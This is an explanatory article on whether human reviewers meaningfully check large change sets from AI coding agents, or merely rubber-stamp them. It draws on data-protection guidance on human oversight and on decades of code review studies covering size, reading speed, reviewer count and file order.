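# Reviewer attention and rubber-stamping of large agent-written change sets

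## From agent work to human approval

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it is added to a team's shared code. For most of the history of code review, people wrote the changes, but now coding agents write them too. A coding agent is an AI system that plans programming work, edits files and runs commands with little step-by-step direction. It can work for minutes or hours on a private copy of the code and then submit all its edits together as one change set, which a person approves or refuses. That approval may be a real check, or it may be rubber-stamping, which means approving in a way that hardly depends on whether the change set is sound.

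### One task from instruction to merge

Suppose a developer asks Copilot cloud agent, the coding agent of the code-hosting platform GitHub, to make an online shop reject expired discount codes. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in the background in its own temporary development environment. It reads the repository (the team's code and its history) and makes its edits on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the shared version unchanged. It can also run automated tests, which execute the code and compare the result with the expected one. A session lasts at most 59 minutes, and each task produces one pull request.

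A pull request is a change set submitted on a platform such as GitHub, along with its description, discussion and approvals. Its main part is the diff, which shows line by line what the change set adds and removes. For the discount codes, the diff might contain forty new lines in the checkout code, a few altered lines elsewhere and some new tests. The reviewer reads the diff, may comment on it, and then either approves the change set or asks for changes, which the agent can make. After approval, someone merges the change set into the shared code. If it turns out to be faulty, the team can revert, or undo, it. A revert restores the code but doesn't correct the orders that the shop got wrong in the meantime, and it only happens after someone notices the fault.

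GitHub asks for human consent at two points in this sequence, which are easy to confuse. The first is permission to run automated workflows on the agent's pull request. By default, these wait until a person clicks a button, because they may have access to secrets and permissions. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove this step. The second, later point is approval of the code itself, in repositories that require it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that approval from the person who asked for the work does not count, so another reviewer has to approve it. This gives the review some independence, but the reviewer may know little about what the developer asked for and why.

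Other companies follow much the same route. OpenAI gives each Codex agent its own cloud container, where the agent edits files and runs tests, and the user can then export the diff as a pull request. Meta engineers call a change set a "diff" and merging it "landing". *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta agent called RACER that generates a change in a sandbox, runs verification steps and submits a diff. At the time of the study, RACER was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions. Either good work by the agent or cursory review could explain that percentage.

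### Why the check comes at the end

With an older kind of AI assistant, the developer watches the edits appear and can stop a wrong approach after ten lines. Developers don't supervise background agents this way, mostly because it would take too much time. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* presents an agent that works on many tasks in parallel, and nobody can follow many sessions at once. Even with a single agent, a developer who watches for an hour doesn't save that hour. It is also reasonable to look away because the agent works in a private copy, where a mistake generally doesn't harm the shared code before the merge.

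All of this depends on the reviewer reading the finished diff well. The reviewer has to infer from it what someone watching the agent would have noticed along the way, such as which approach the agent abandoned or which part of the instruction it interpreted loosely. Some of this information is recorded, since GitHub keeps logs of the agent's steps and Codex cites terminal output as evidence of what it did, but someone has to open and read those records. GitHub also lets developers ask for a plan before the agent writes any code, so they can judge the approach earlier. But a sound plan can still be implemented badly, so reviewers still have to catch faults in the final diff.

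An agent that runs the tests before submitting will usually have fixed whatever they caught, which makes review harder in one respect because the remaining defects are mostly silent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. A reviewer's sense that a change set looks fine is therefore weak evidence that it needs no closer look.

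In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Osmani (2026) argues that review used to keep pace with coding by luck, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph. Osmani concludes that the constraint is now the time a person takes to become confident that the change is right, which has not gotten shorter.

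### What review is for

Teams use code review for more than finding defects. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) names two purposes: to find and fix problems before they ship, and to build a shared understanding of the code across the team. (Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.) Adams and colleagues add that developers keep to higher standards when they know that peers will examine their work. It is unclear whether agents respond in a similar way, although the developer who assigned the task may still care what colleagues think of the result.

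Human approval also helps establish who is responsible for a change. Every commit (a recorded set of edits) that the agent makes on GitHub also carries the name of the developer who assigned the work, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. An approval adds the name of someone who accepted the work.

A review can do one of these jobs and fail at another. A reviewer may learn a lot about the system from a diff but miss its one serious bug. A team may catch most bugs automatically while its members understand less and less of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's position that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. A person can also approve a change, and be recorded as responsible for it, without reading any of it. On automated decisions in general, EDPS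 (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. The discussion below is mainly about finding defects, because claims of human oversight usually rest on that job.

### When an approval carries information

A review is meaningful in this sense only if the reviewer would approve a defective change set less often than a sound one. If the reviewer would approve both equally often, the approval is no evidence of whether the code is sound.

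Suppose 100 of 1,000 change sets are defective. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the defective ones and 5% of the sound ones approves 40 defective and 855 sound ones. About 4.5% of the approved change sets are then defective, less than half the original 10%. A reviewer who approves 98% of both kinds approves 98 defective and 882 sound ones, so the defective share stays at 10%. The table adds two more cases.

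| Reviewer's habit | Defective approved (of 100) | Sound approved (of 900) | Share of approved change sets that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 60% of defective, 5% of sound | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Refuses 2% of both | 98 | 882 | 10% |
| Refuses 50% of both | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Refuses 20% of defective, none of sound | 80 | 900 | 8.2% |

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer filters out defective work. A reviewer who refuses half of all change sets at random looks strict but doesn't lower the share of defects among those approved. Two reviewers in the table each approve exactly 980 change sets, but only the one who refuses nothing but defective work lowers that share.

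In general, let *d* be the share of submitted change sets that are defective, *a* the chance that a defective one gets approval and *s* the chance that a sound one does. The defective share among approved change sets is then

*d·a* / (*d·a* + (1 − *d*)·*s*).

When *a* equals *s*, the expression reduces to *d*. An approval multiplies the odds of a defect by *a*/*s*, which is close to 1 when the reviewer is rubber-stamping. For the reviewer who refuses 60% of defective change sets and 5% of sound ones, the ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so the odds fall from one defective change set for every 9 sound ones to roughly one for every 21.

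Psychologists have long studied this kind of problem as signal detection, in which an observer has to tell a signal from noise and can either miss a signal or report one that isn't there. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies this framework to monitoring AI systems. One of its preconditions for successful monitoring is that the person can notice the relevant cues, which a poor interface or too little time may prevent.

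The formula also implies that as agents improve, a larger share of a reviewer's refusals will be mistaken. Suppose the same reviewer, who refuses 60% of defective change sets and 5% of sound ones, reviews 1,000 change sets of which only 1% are defective. The review still works, because the defective share falls to about 0.4% after approval. But the reviewer refuses 6 defective change sets and about 50 sound ones, so roughly nine refusals in ten are mistaken. When 10% of change sets were defective, more than half of the refusals were right. A reviewer whose objections are nearly always unfounded has an understandable reason to object less.

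The model is crude because it treats every change set as either sound or defective and counts one verdict on each. In practice, a large change set can contain several defects. The reviewer may find one, send the work back, and approve the corrected version with the others still in it.

### What a reviewer needs

Rubber-stamping is also a problem in European data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under the EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result. Oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token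 gesture", and the person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it.

These rules cover decisions about people, not the merging of code. But they address the same weakness, a person whose presence doesn't affect the outcome, and the conditions that AEPD derives from them apply to code review with little change.

Whether a reviewer has enough time is the easiest to check. AEPD imagines an employee who must rule on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which comes to 21 pages a minute. It is clear from the pace alone that the employee isn't basing those rulings on reading the reports. Whether the reviewer has the right knowledge is harder to establish. In AEPD's example, only a health professional in the right specialty can dispute an automated diagnosis, and a change to payment code likewise calls for someone who understands the payment system. The reviewer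 also needs information beyond the output itself, which for a change set would include the instruction the agent received, the test results and the surrounding code that the diff leaves out.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to let a person influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. People may also be unable to use authority they formally have. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes how Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to classify job seekers between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the right to override it, but heavy workloads, thin training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from intervening effectively.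 Sterz and colleagues also require self-control, which includes staying attentive during dull work, and the intention to reduce risk. A reviewer who mainly wants to clear a queue may lack that intention even if every other condition is met.

Meeting these conditions makes a real check possible but does not prove that one takes place. Most of the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers such conditions, including realistic timeframes, a maximum workload per shift and the power to halt a system without reprisal. One item comes closer to the test itself by recommending that artificial anomalies be injected regularly and that the accuracy and speed of operators' responses be recorded. A software team could do the same by planting known defects in change sets that it will not release. The results and the refusal rate for sound change sets would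 provide the two numbers the formula needs.

### How much there is to approve

Time is the condition most obviously under pressure. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026, and over 30,000 a day as of September, into its monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many projects. The September figure may be closer to a peak than to a monthly average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, by the programmer Willison (2026), reproduces a chart from the company's post that shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Growth was steep in either case. If a person spent five minutes on each change set, reviewing 2,500 would occupy about 26 people for a full eight-hour day, and reviewing 30,000 would occupy more than 310.

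Adams and colleagues found that over one year at Meta, the lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% and the diffs per developer per month by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to agents. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Meta has since handed part of the review work to an automated system, and the Claude Code team has similarly moved most of its reading to machines.

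If the two growth rates applied to the same diffs, multiplying them would show each developer now producing about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. This is a rough estimate because the first rate covers only human-landed diffs. If colleagues had to read all those lines in the same number of hours as before, each line would get about a third of the time it used to get.

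## How size and reading speed affect the defects found

Reviewers who have a third of the time per line will presumably miss more defects, but how many more depends on how detection changes with reading speed and the amount of code. Software engineers have collected figures on both since the 1970s, when code review meant a formal meeting. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure at IBM. About four people took part, usually a trained moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester. Each studied the code alone before the meeting. In the meeting, one of them paraphrased every piece of logic aloud while the team looked for errors. They recorded the errors and left the repairs for later.

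Fagan planned inspections by rate, the number of lines reviewed per hour. For systems programming (operating systems and similar software), the rates were 125 lines an hour for individual preparation and 150 for the meeting. He limited sessions to two hours because teams became less efficient after that until they had done something else for a while, but he allowed two sessions a day. At these rates, 1,000 lines take each person 8 hours of preparation and about 6 hours 40 minutes of meetings. A team of four therefore spends nearly 59 hours on them before fixing any defects.

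These were conservative figures for scheduling, and Fagan expected projects to replace them with their own. In a much faster case from the same article, a team at the insurer Aetna inspected the code of a 4,439-statement business program at 709 statements an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting. Even so, the design and code inspections together found 82% of the errors known after six months of use. Fagan estimated that business programs could be inspected at four to six times the rate for systems programs. A year later, IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) told each site to adapt the time estimates to its own circumstances.

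### The Cisco study

Formal inspections are expensive, and most teams now review changes in a software tool without meeting. The best-known limits for this kind of review come from a study at the network company Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review software. According to SmartBear's article in CM Crossroads, 50 developers on three continents used its Code Collaborator tool for ten months ending in May 2006. They did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of a teleconferencing system. That averages 1,280 lines a review, more than three times the article's recommended maximum, although a few very large reviews could account for much of this.

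The tool recorded lines, hours and defects, but the analysts did not trust the defect log. Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that they instead picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. They counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a defect. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the sampled reviews. The average defect density was 32 defects per thousand lines reviewed.

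SmartBear drew three limits from the data. Reviewers should look at no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, because defect density dropped sharply above 200. They should read fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour. Reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour found an above-average density of defects, while density was below average in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour. They should also stop after 60 to 90 minutes, though this limit has the least direct support in the data. The CM Crossroads article gets one hour by dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour, then cites other studies and the general experience that concentration fades.

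SmartBear had an obvious interest in the outcome. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the project was a study of lightweight review "using our tool". That interest matters most for the claim, which Conley also relays, that reviewers at Cisco found defects seven times as fast as reviewers in four studies of traditional methods. Nobody at Cisco formally inspected the same code for comparison. The main problem with the size and speed limits is arithmetic, not SmartBear's interest, because the limits would suit any vendor's tool or none.

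### Why the curve would fall anyway

The size limit comes from a chart of defect density against the number of lines under review. Density is defects found divided by lines, so the number of lines affects both axes. Even if reviewers found the same number of defects in every review, density would fall as reviews got longer. In the invented example below, the reviewer finds four defects every time.

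| Lines reviewed | Defects found | Defects found per 1,000 lines | Share found if the code holds 40 defects per 1,000 lines | Share found if every change set holds 5 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 40 | 100% | 80% |
| 200 | 4 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 25% | 80% |
| 800 | 4 | 5 | 12.5% | 80% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.25% | 80% |

Density halves each time the number of lines doubles, so it falls by 20 points between 100 and 200 lines but by only 2.5 between 800 and 1,600. On a chart, the curve seems to flatten out past about 400 lines, although nothing about the reviewer changes there. SmartBear's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review* describes density as "almost zero after 400" lines. A curve like the one in the table would also look close to zero past 400 lines on a chart scaled to fit the Cisco sample's densities of up to 130.

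The last two columns give the detection rate, the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds, under two assumptions about the code. If defects are spread evenly, the four defects found are all of those in a 100-line change set but only a sixteenth of those in a 1,600-line one, so the reviewer does much worse on large change sets. If every change set holds five defects regardless of length, perhaps because the extra lines are mechanical, the reviewer finds four of the five each time. The density column is the same under both assumptions, so it can't be used to tell whether reviewers get worse as change sets grow, or at what size they start to.

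Other researchers had noticed the problem before the Cisco study. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) advise caution about an earlier analysis of code inspections because it had size "on both sides of the equation". They also cite evidence that larger pieces of software contain proportionally fewer defects. If so, defect density would fall even faster in large reviews without reviewers performing any worse.

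SmartBear's chart of density against speed has a related weakness, since a long change set can both raise lines per hour and lower defects per line. Conley reports that the study concluded reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, whatever the size of the review. Density is defects per hour divided by lines per hour, so at a steady 15 defects an hour it must fall from 50 per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour to 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000.

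If the hourly figure really were steady, slow reading would still help, because another hour on the same code would turn up another 15 defects until few were left. But the evidence for a steady rate is weak. It is mainly that 94% of reviews stayed below 20 defects an hour, and 61% of reviews in the sample had a rate of zero because they found nothing. A steady rate also fits badly with SmartBear's own warning that detection plummets after 90 minutes. And finding defects may be partly what slows reviewers down, since they stop to describe and discuss each fault, which lowers their lines per hour.

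### Defects found and defects present

For the Cisco study, SmartBear counted the defects reviewers found but had no count of those they missed, so it could not calculate the share found. Its data therefore can't support the claim, common in code review advice, that reading 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes will find 70 to 90% of the defects. Without another source, that figure is best treated as a guess.

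Measuring a detection rate requires an estimate of the total number of defects, which is hard to get even in a careful experiment. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, considered three methods for a project at the telecommunications company Lucent. The first was to assume that all code has the same density of defects, which is convenient but inaccurate. The second was to estimate the total from the overlap in the defects that reviewers found, as biologists estimate a fish population by catching, marking and recatching fish. This failed because reviewers often found completely different defects. The third and best method was to count the defects found during later testing and use, but the results would arrive long after the project ended and might still be incomplete.

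Fagan's 82% comes from a count of this last kind. For a systems programming project, Fagan put the share at about two thirds, again for design and code inspections together. Kemerer and Paulk found in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009) that developers who read at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half the defects in their code reviews and nearly two thirds in their design reviews. In *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which analyzed data from similar training courses, design reviews caught 53% of the defects developers had introduced during design. Most of these results are below 70%, and they probably overstate the true rates, because the totals leave out defects that nobody found.

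Studies also define defects very differently. In the Lucent experiment, only 18% of the issues that teams recorded in meetings were true defects, meaning violations of requirements or design, or inefficiencies. Another 60% concerned readability and coding style, and the remaining 22% required no change. The Cisco definition would count the style changes as defects. If the Cisco reviews found a similar mix, most of the 32 defects they reported per thousand lines were not faults in the program's behavior.

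### Better evidence on reading speed

Kemerer and Paulk avoid several of these problems. They studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers following the Personal Software Process, a training method in which people review their own work and record their time and the defects they find at each stage. They measured the share of defects removed, so program length did not figure in both reading speed and the outcome. Reading speed remained a significant factor after the analysis accounted for developer ability and other variables. Controlling for ability is important because weak developers might both read quickly and miss many defects, without one causing the other.

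But these developers already knew what their code was supposed to do. Someone approving an agent's change set didn't plan the code and may be seeing all of it for the first time. The result is therefore better evidence for reading slowly in general than for reviewing agent-written changes at 200 lines an hour.

Laitenberger and colleagues analysed 340 team reviews of other people's work at a Lucent site in Nuremberg, 101 of them code reviews. They modelled the number of defects found rather than the defect density. The model allowed size to affect that number both directly and by leading reviewers to prepare longer. For code, preparation effort had a standardised coefficient of 0.56. This means that, for code of the same size, reviews with one standard deviation more effort found about half a standard deviation more defects (on logarithmic scales). The direct effect of size was 0.13 and not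 statistically significant.

Larger size led to more preparation, but the effect was weak, with a coefficient of 0.29. A review of twice as much code typically got much less than twice the effort, which explains what goes wrong in large reviews more usefully than the density curve does. The researchers also found diminishing returns to effort, which they attributed to tiredness, deadlines and the remaining defects being harder to find. Much of the variation remained unexplained. Total effort combines the number of reviewers with the time each one spent, so the main result does not isolate reading speed, although effort per reviewer gave similar results.

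The largest collection of inspection data supports slow reading, with some qualifications. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) covers 2,529 NASA inspections of code, designs, requirements and other documents. Inspections that kept to the recommended number of pages an hour found an average of 13.8 defects, compared with 6.5 for the others. Since these are counts per inspection, a shared denominator can't have produced the difference. The slower inspections also took more total effort and found fewer defects per hour of effort.

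The NASA effect came from inspections before 1995, however. In the later data, inspections at the recommended speed found 4.4 defects and the others 4.1, not a significant difference. Only 23 of the later inspections kept to the recommended speed, so a real effect could have been missed. Meetings that exceeded the two-hour limit found 23.6 defects on average, against 7.1 for shorter ones, and also found more per page. Some of those long meetings may have been several short ones recorded as a single total, and the researchers regarded the results as preliminary.

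### More reviewers and more discussion

If one person can't read a change set slowly enough, a team might add more reviewers. Laitenberger and colleagues give the simplest reason to expect this to help. If each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of finding a given defect, two together have a 64% chance and four have an 87% chance. In general, *k* independent reviewers who each have a chance *p* of finding the defect will together find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

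Porter and colleagues ran an 18-month experiment on a working project to build a new compiler. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers, and one or two inspection sessions, to each unit of code, and drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. The project completed 88 inspections. Teams of four found no more defects than teams of two, and both did better than a single reviewer. Two teams working separately did no better than one team with the same total number of people. Reviewers rarely found the same defects, so duplicated work doesn't explain these results. The researchers suspected that bigger teams dismissed more potential defects in their meetings, possibly including some real ones.

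Random assignment makes this experiment stronger than the others because it spread easy and difficult code across the arrangements. But Porter and colleagues did not randomise the size of the code or the reading speed. Units averaged about 300 lines, and the organisation generally allowed at most 300 lines in two hours. A second session also meant that a second team read the same unit, so the results don't show whether splitting a large change set would help. They suggest that a repository requiring one approval uses the weakest arrangement tested, although only seven inspections had a single reviewer in a single session.

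Researchers can also judge reviews by the defects that users encounter later. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) counted the defects that developers fixed in each component of three open-source systems in the six months after a release. The systems were Qt, an application framework, and VTK and ITK, which process images. The statistical models controlled for other likely causes of defects, such as component size and earlier defects.

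Components with more of their changes reviewed tended to have fewer defects, but this was significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, 222 of the 254 components with later defects (87%) had every change reviewed, close to the 90% among all components. VTK had too few fully reviewed components to analyse separately. Among fully reviewed components in the other three releases, those with more changes that went in without any comment from a colleague had more defects. Neglect could explain part of this. Some Qt components kept for compatibility with an older version had almost no discussion, perhaps because the team had moved on to newer features.

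Hasty review was significant in only one of the three releases. The measure of haste was crude, because nobody records when a reviewer starts to read. McIntosh and colleagues called a review hasty if the time from submission to approval was too short to read the change at 200 lines an hour. A one-minute glance at a 400-line change set that had waited overnight would not count as hasty. The mixed result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of reading speed.

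The evidence on comments is also indirect, but it favours smaller change sets. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird used an automatic classifier to sort about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects by whether the change's author would judge them useful. The proportion of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change set rose. Turzo and Bosu later found that usefulness also declines with the number of lines added or modified.

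Although these proportions fall, the absolute number of useful comments grows with larger reviews, according to slides by Czerwonka on the same Microsoft study. The slides also report that usefulness is fairly stable below about 20 files. Many useful comments aren't about faults, however. In interviews, developers valued suggestions about which interfaces to use and often considered remarks on naming and layout somewhat useful. Reviewers might therefore make many useful comments on a large change set and still miss its most serious defect.

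### Four thousand lines in twenty minutes

Suppose a coding agent submits 4,000 changed lines and a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. One careful reading takes 13.3 hours. That is 9 to 14 sessions of 60 to 90 minutes each, or five to seven working days at two sessions a day.

| Lines per hour | Where the rate comes from | Time for 4,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Fagan, preparation for systems code | 32 hours |
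| 200 | Kemerer and Paulk, recommended maximum | 20 hours |
| 300 | CM Crossroads, cautious end of the Cisco limit | 13.3 hours |
| 500 | CM Crossroads, upper end of the Cisco limit | 8 hours |
| 709 | Fagan, preparation for the Aetna program | 5.6 hours |
| 12,000 | A 20-minute approval | 20 minutes |

A reviewer who approves the change set after 20 minutes has gone through it at 12,000 lines an hour, or more than three lines a second. That is 17 times the fastest of the other rates. According to the CM Crossroads article, a rate above 1,000 lines an hour is a sign that the reviewer isn't really looking at the code. The disagreement about whether 200 or 500 lines an hour is the better limit doesn't matter here, because this rate is far above both.

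The reviewer may have read a small part carefully and skipped the rest. Twenty minutes at 300 lines an hour covers 100 lines, or 2.5% of the change set. If the change set contains one defect, which is equally likely to be on any line, and the reviewer catches half of the defects in the lines they read, they have a 1.25% chance of catching it. An approval then lowers the odds of a defect by only about 1%, even if the reviewer never rejects a defect-free change set. The five minutes per change set assumed earlier for Anthropic's merges would cover 25 lines, and the calculation is similar.

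Reviewers choose which lines to read, and one who knows the system may go straight to the hundred that carry most of the risk, so the 20 minutes could be well spent. But the approval would be evidence only about those hundred lines and the reviewer's choice of them, and the record of an approval doesn't usually show which lines the reviewer read or why.

### What a line count leaves out

The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of how much reading a change set needs. If an agent renames a function that appears on 1,500 lines, the diff shows 1,500 lines removed and 1,500 added, but a reviewer can check most of them with a search. Generated files, such as lists of exact library versions, can add thousands of lines that nobody reads one by one. Generating the file again and comparing the results is a better check.

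A single changed line may determine who can open customer records. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would read it in 12 seconds. To judge it properly, the reviewer may have to check all the code that relies on the old rule, none of which appears in the diff. SmartBear partly allowed for this by advising reviewers to take at least five minutes, even for one line.

Suppose the 4,000 lines consist of 3,000 from the rename, 800 in a generated file and 200 of new logic. Reading the new logic at 300 lines an hour takes 40 minutes, so the 20-minute approval is twice as fast as it should be instead of 40 times, not counting the time for the mechanical checks. Those checks are necessary because an agent can make a real change in the middle of a rename, and one altered condition is easy to miss among thousands of nearly identical lines.

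Researchers measure size in different units. Fagan counted program statements and left out comments. McIntosh and colleagues measured change as lines added plus lines removed, so an edited line counted twice. Shull and Seaman used pages, and Bosu and colleagues used files. A 400-line limit taken from one study may therefore allow much more or much less code when a team applies it to its own diff totals.

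### How far the limits carry over

There is fairly strong evidence that reviewers who read faster find fewer defects. This holds for developers checking their own programs, after accounting for ability, and the effort data from Nuremberg and the older NASA inspections agree with it. None of these studies assigned reading speeds at random, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

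The case for a universal limit at 400 lines is weak. In Nuremberg the median code review covered 1,450 lines and the median number of defects found was 14, so reviewers don't stop finding defects at 400 lines. The data don't show whether they missed a larger share than they would have in smaller reviews. Shull and Seaman plotted inspection results against meeting length, pages per hour and team size, and saw no obvious natural thresholds. Small change sets may well be easier to review for other reasons, and 400 lines is a reasonable working rule for a team that has no data of its own, but it is a convention, and a change set of 450 lines isn't unsafe just because it exceeds it.

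The data on reading speed all come from code that people wrote, so it is unknown whether any of these numbers apply to agent-written code. Agents may write in a uniform style that people can read faster, but the silent defects that get past an agent's own tests may require slower reading than the mix of faults that Fagan's teams dealt with. A team that already tests its reviewers with planted defects could get its own figures by randomly assigning them agent-written change sets of 200, 800 and 4,000 lines, then comparing the time spent and the share of planted defects found.

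## Why reviewers miss defects in long change sets

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed code for as long as they liked. On average, they found 59% of the defects in a small change set of 31 lines, but 35% in two larger ones of 233 and 490 lines. They reviewed the small one first, and all three came from a text editor that none of the developers had contributed to. The researchers had planted defects, so unlike SmartBear they knew how many there were to find.

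Those averages mix easy and hard defects, so the researchers also compared a single type, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. Of the 25 people who got the 490-line change set as their first large one, 19 had found the swap in the small change set, but only 9 found a particular swap in the large one. Nobody who missed the swap in the small change set found the one in the large change set. This is better evidence than any density curve that the detection rate falls as change sets grow, although everyone reviewed the small change set first and the comparison covered only one type of defect.

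The experiment doesn't show why the rate falls. Researchers have proposed several causes, and they have tested only some of them on code.

### Holding several files in mind

The swapped values are what Baum and colleagues call a delocalized defect, one that a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. Suppose one file in the online shop stores a discount code's expiry time in universal time, and another compares it with the customer's local time. Each file looks right by itself. To notice the fault, the reviewer has to remember the first file while reading the second, perhaps a thousand lines later. This depends on working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person is using it.

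Baum and colleagues measured working memory in 45 of the participants with a test in which people memorise letters while doing arithmetic. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the number of delocalized defects found and −0.01 with the number of other defects. Developers with low scores seldom found many delocalized defects, while those with high scores sometimes found many and sometimes few. Time spent on the review was a stronger predictor than working memory.

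Memory limits modestly affect code review for one class of defect, but they may not explain the drop from 59% to 35%. If overload caused it, developers with less working memory should have shown a larger drop when they moved to the large change sets, and the researchers found no reliable sign of this. They concluded that they could not tell whether developers were overloaded or had decided to put in less effort than the task needed.

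Participants' review times suggest that effort partly explains the missed defects. They spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the 31 lines, which is about 220 lines an hour, and 24 minutes on the 490 lines, which is more than 1,200 an hour. Some of the 490 lines were only moved code, which partly justified the faster reading. Speed also can't fully explain the missed defects. Participants read the 233-line change set at about 520 lines an hour, less than half as fast as the longer one, and found the same share of its defects, 35%. The two change sets contained different defects, though, so the comparison is loose.

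### Files near the end of the list

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers read them in that order. According to Bacchelli (2022), an earlier study found that in more than half of reviews, reviewers started with the first file shown, and almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in order. If they run out of time or patience, the files they neglect will often be those near the end of the alphabet.

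In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. They found that later files received fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. But comments are a poor measure of defects found, and a file's alphabetical position may be related to its contents, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

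In the experiment, 106 participants reviewed a change set of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. One file left out a condition, so customers at membership level 2 didn't get their discount. Another lacked a "break" statement, so orders to the UK also incurred the surcharge meant for countries not on the list. The researchers randomly chose which of these two files came first and which came last, and renamed the files so that the order still looked alphabetical.

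| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount condition | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount defect is statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues describe it as 64% lower odds, which is easy to misread as a 64% lower chance. The chance fell by about two fifths, from 61% to 36%. That is still a large effect for a change set of about 250 lines, which is within SmartBear's size limit. Participants also had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The effect might be bigger with a list of forty files, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

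Repository data cover longer lists of files but use cruder measures. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. With each additional file, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%, which compounds to about 60% over ten more files. Later bugs differed much less by file position. Files in first position went on to appear in a bug fix 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for files in thirtieth position. The researchers identified bug fixes by keywords in commit messages. This measure marks more than half of all files as buggy, so it probably includes many that had no defect when reviewed. The paper presents the result as an association because files late in the alphabet may differ in other ways.

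Developers seem to recognise the problem in general but not in their own work. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, a survey of 1,355 developers (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), 63.9% were concerned that the default order might make them miss bugs. But in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 73% of participants said that position had made no difference to whether they found the discount defect.

### Rare defects and the threshold for objecting

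People searching for something miss it more often when it is rarely there, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment on this by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists have since found the effect with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards. This evidence comes from people looking at images, and how well it applies to reading code is unknown.

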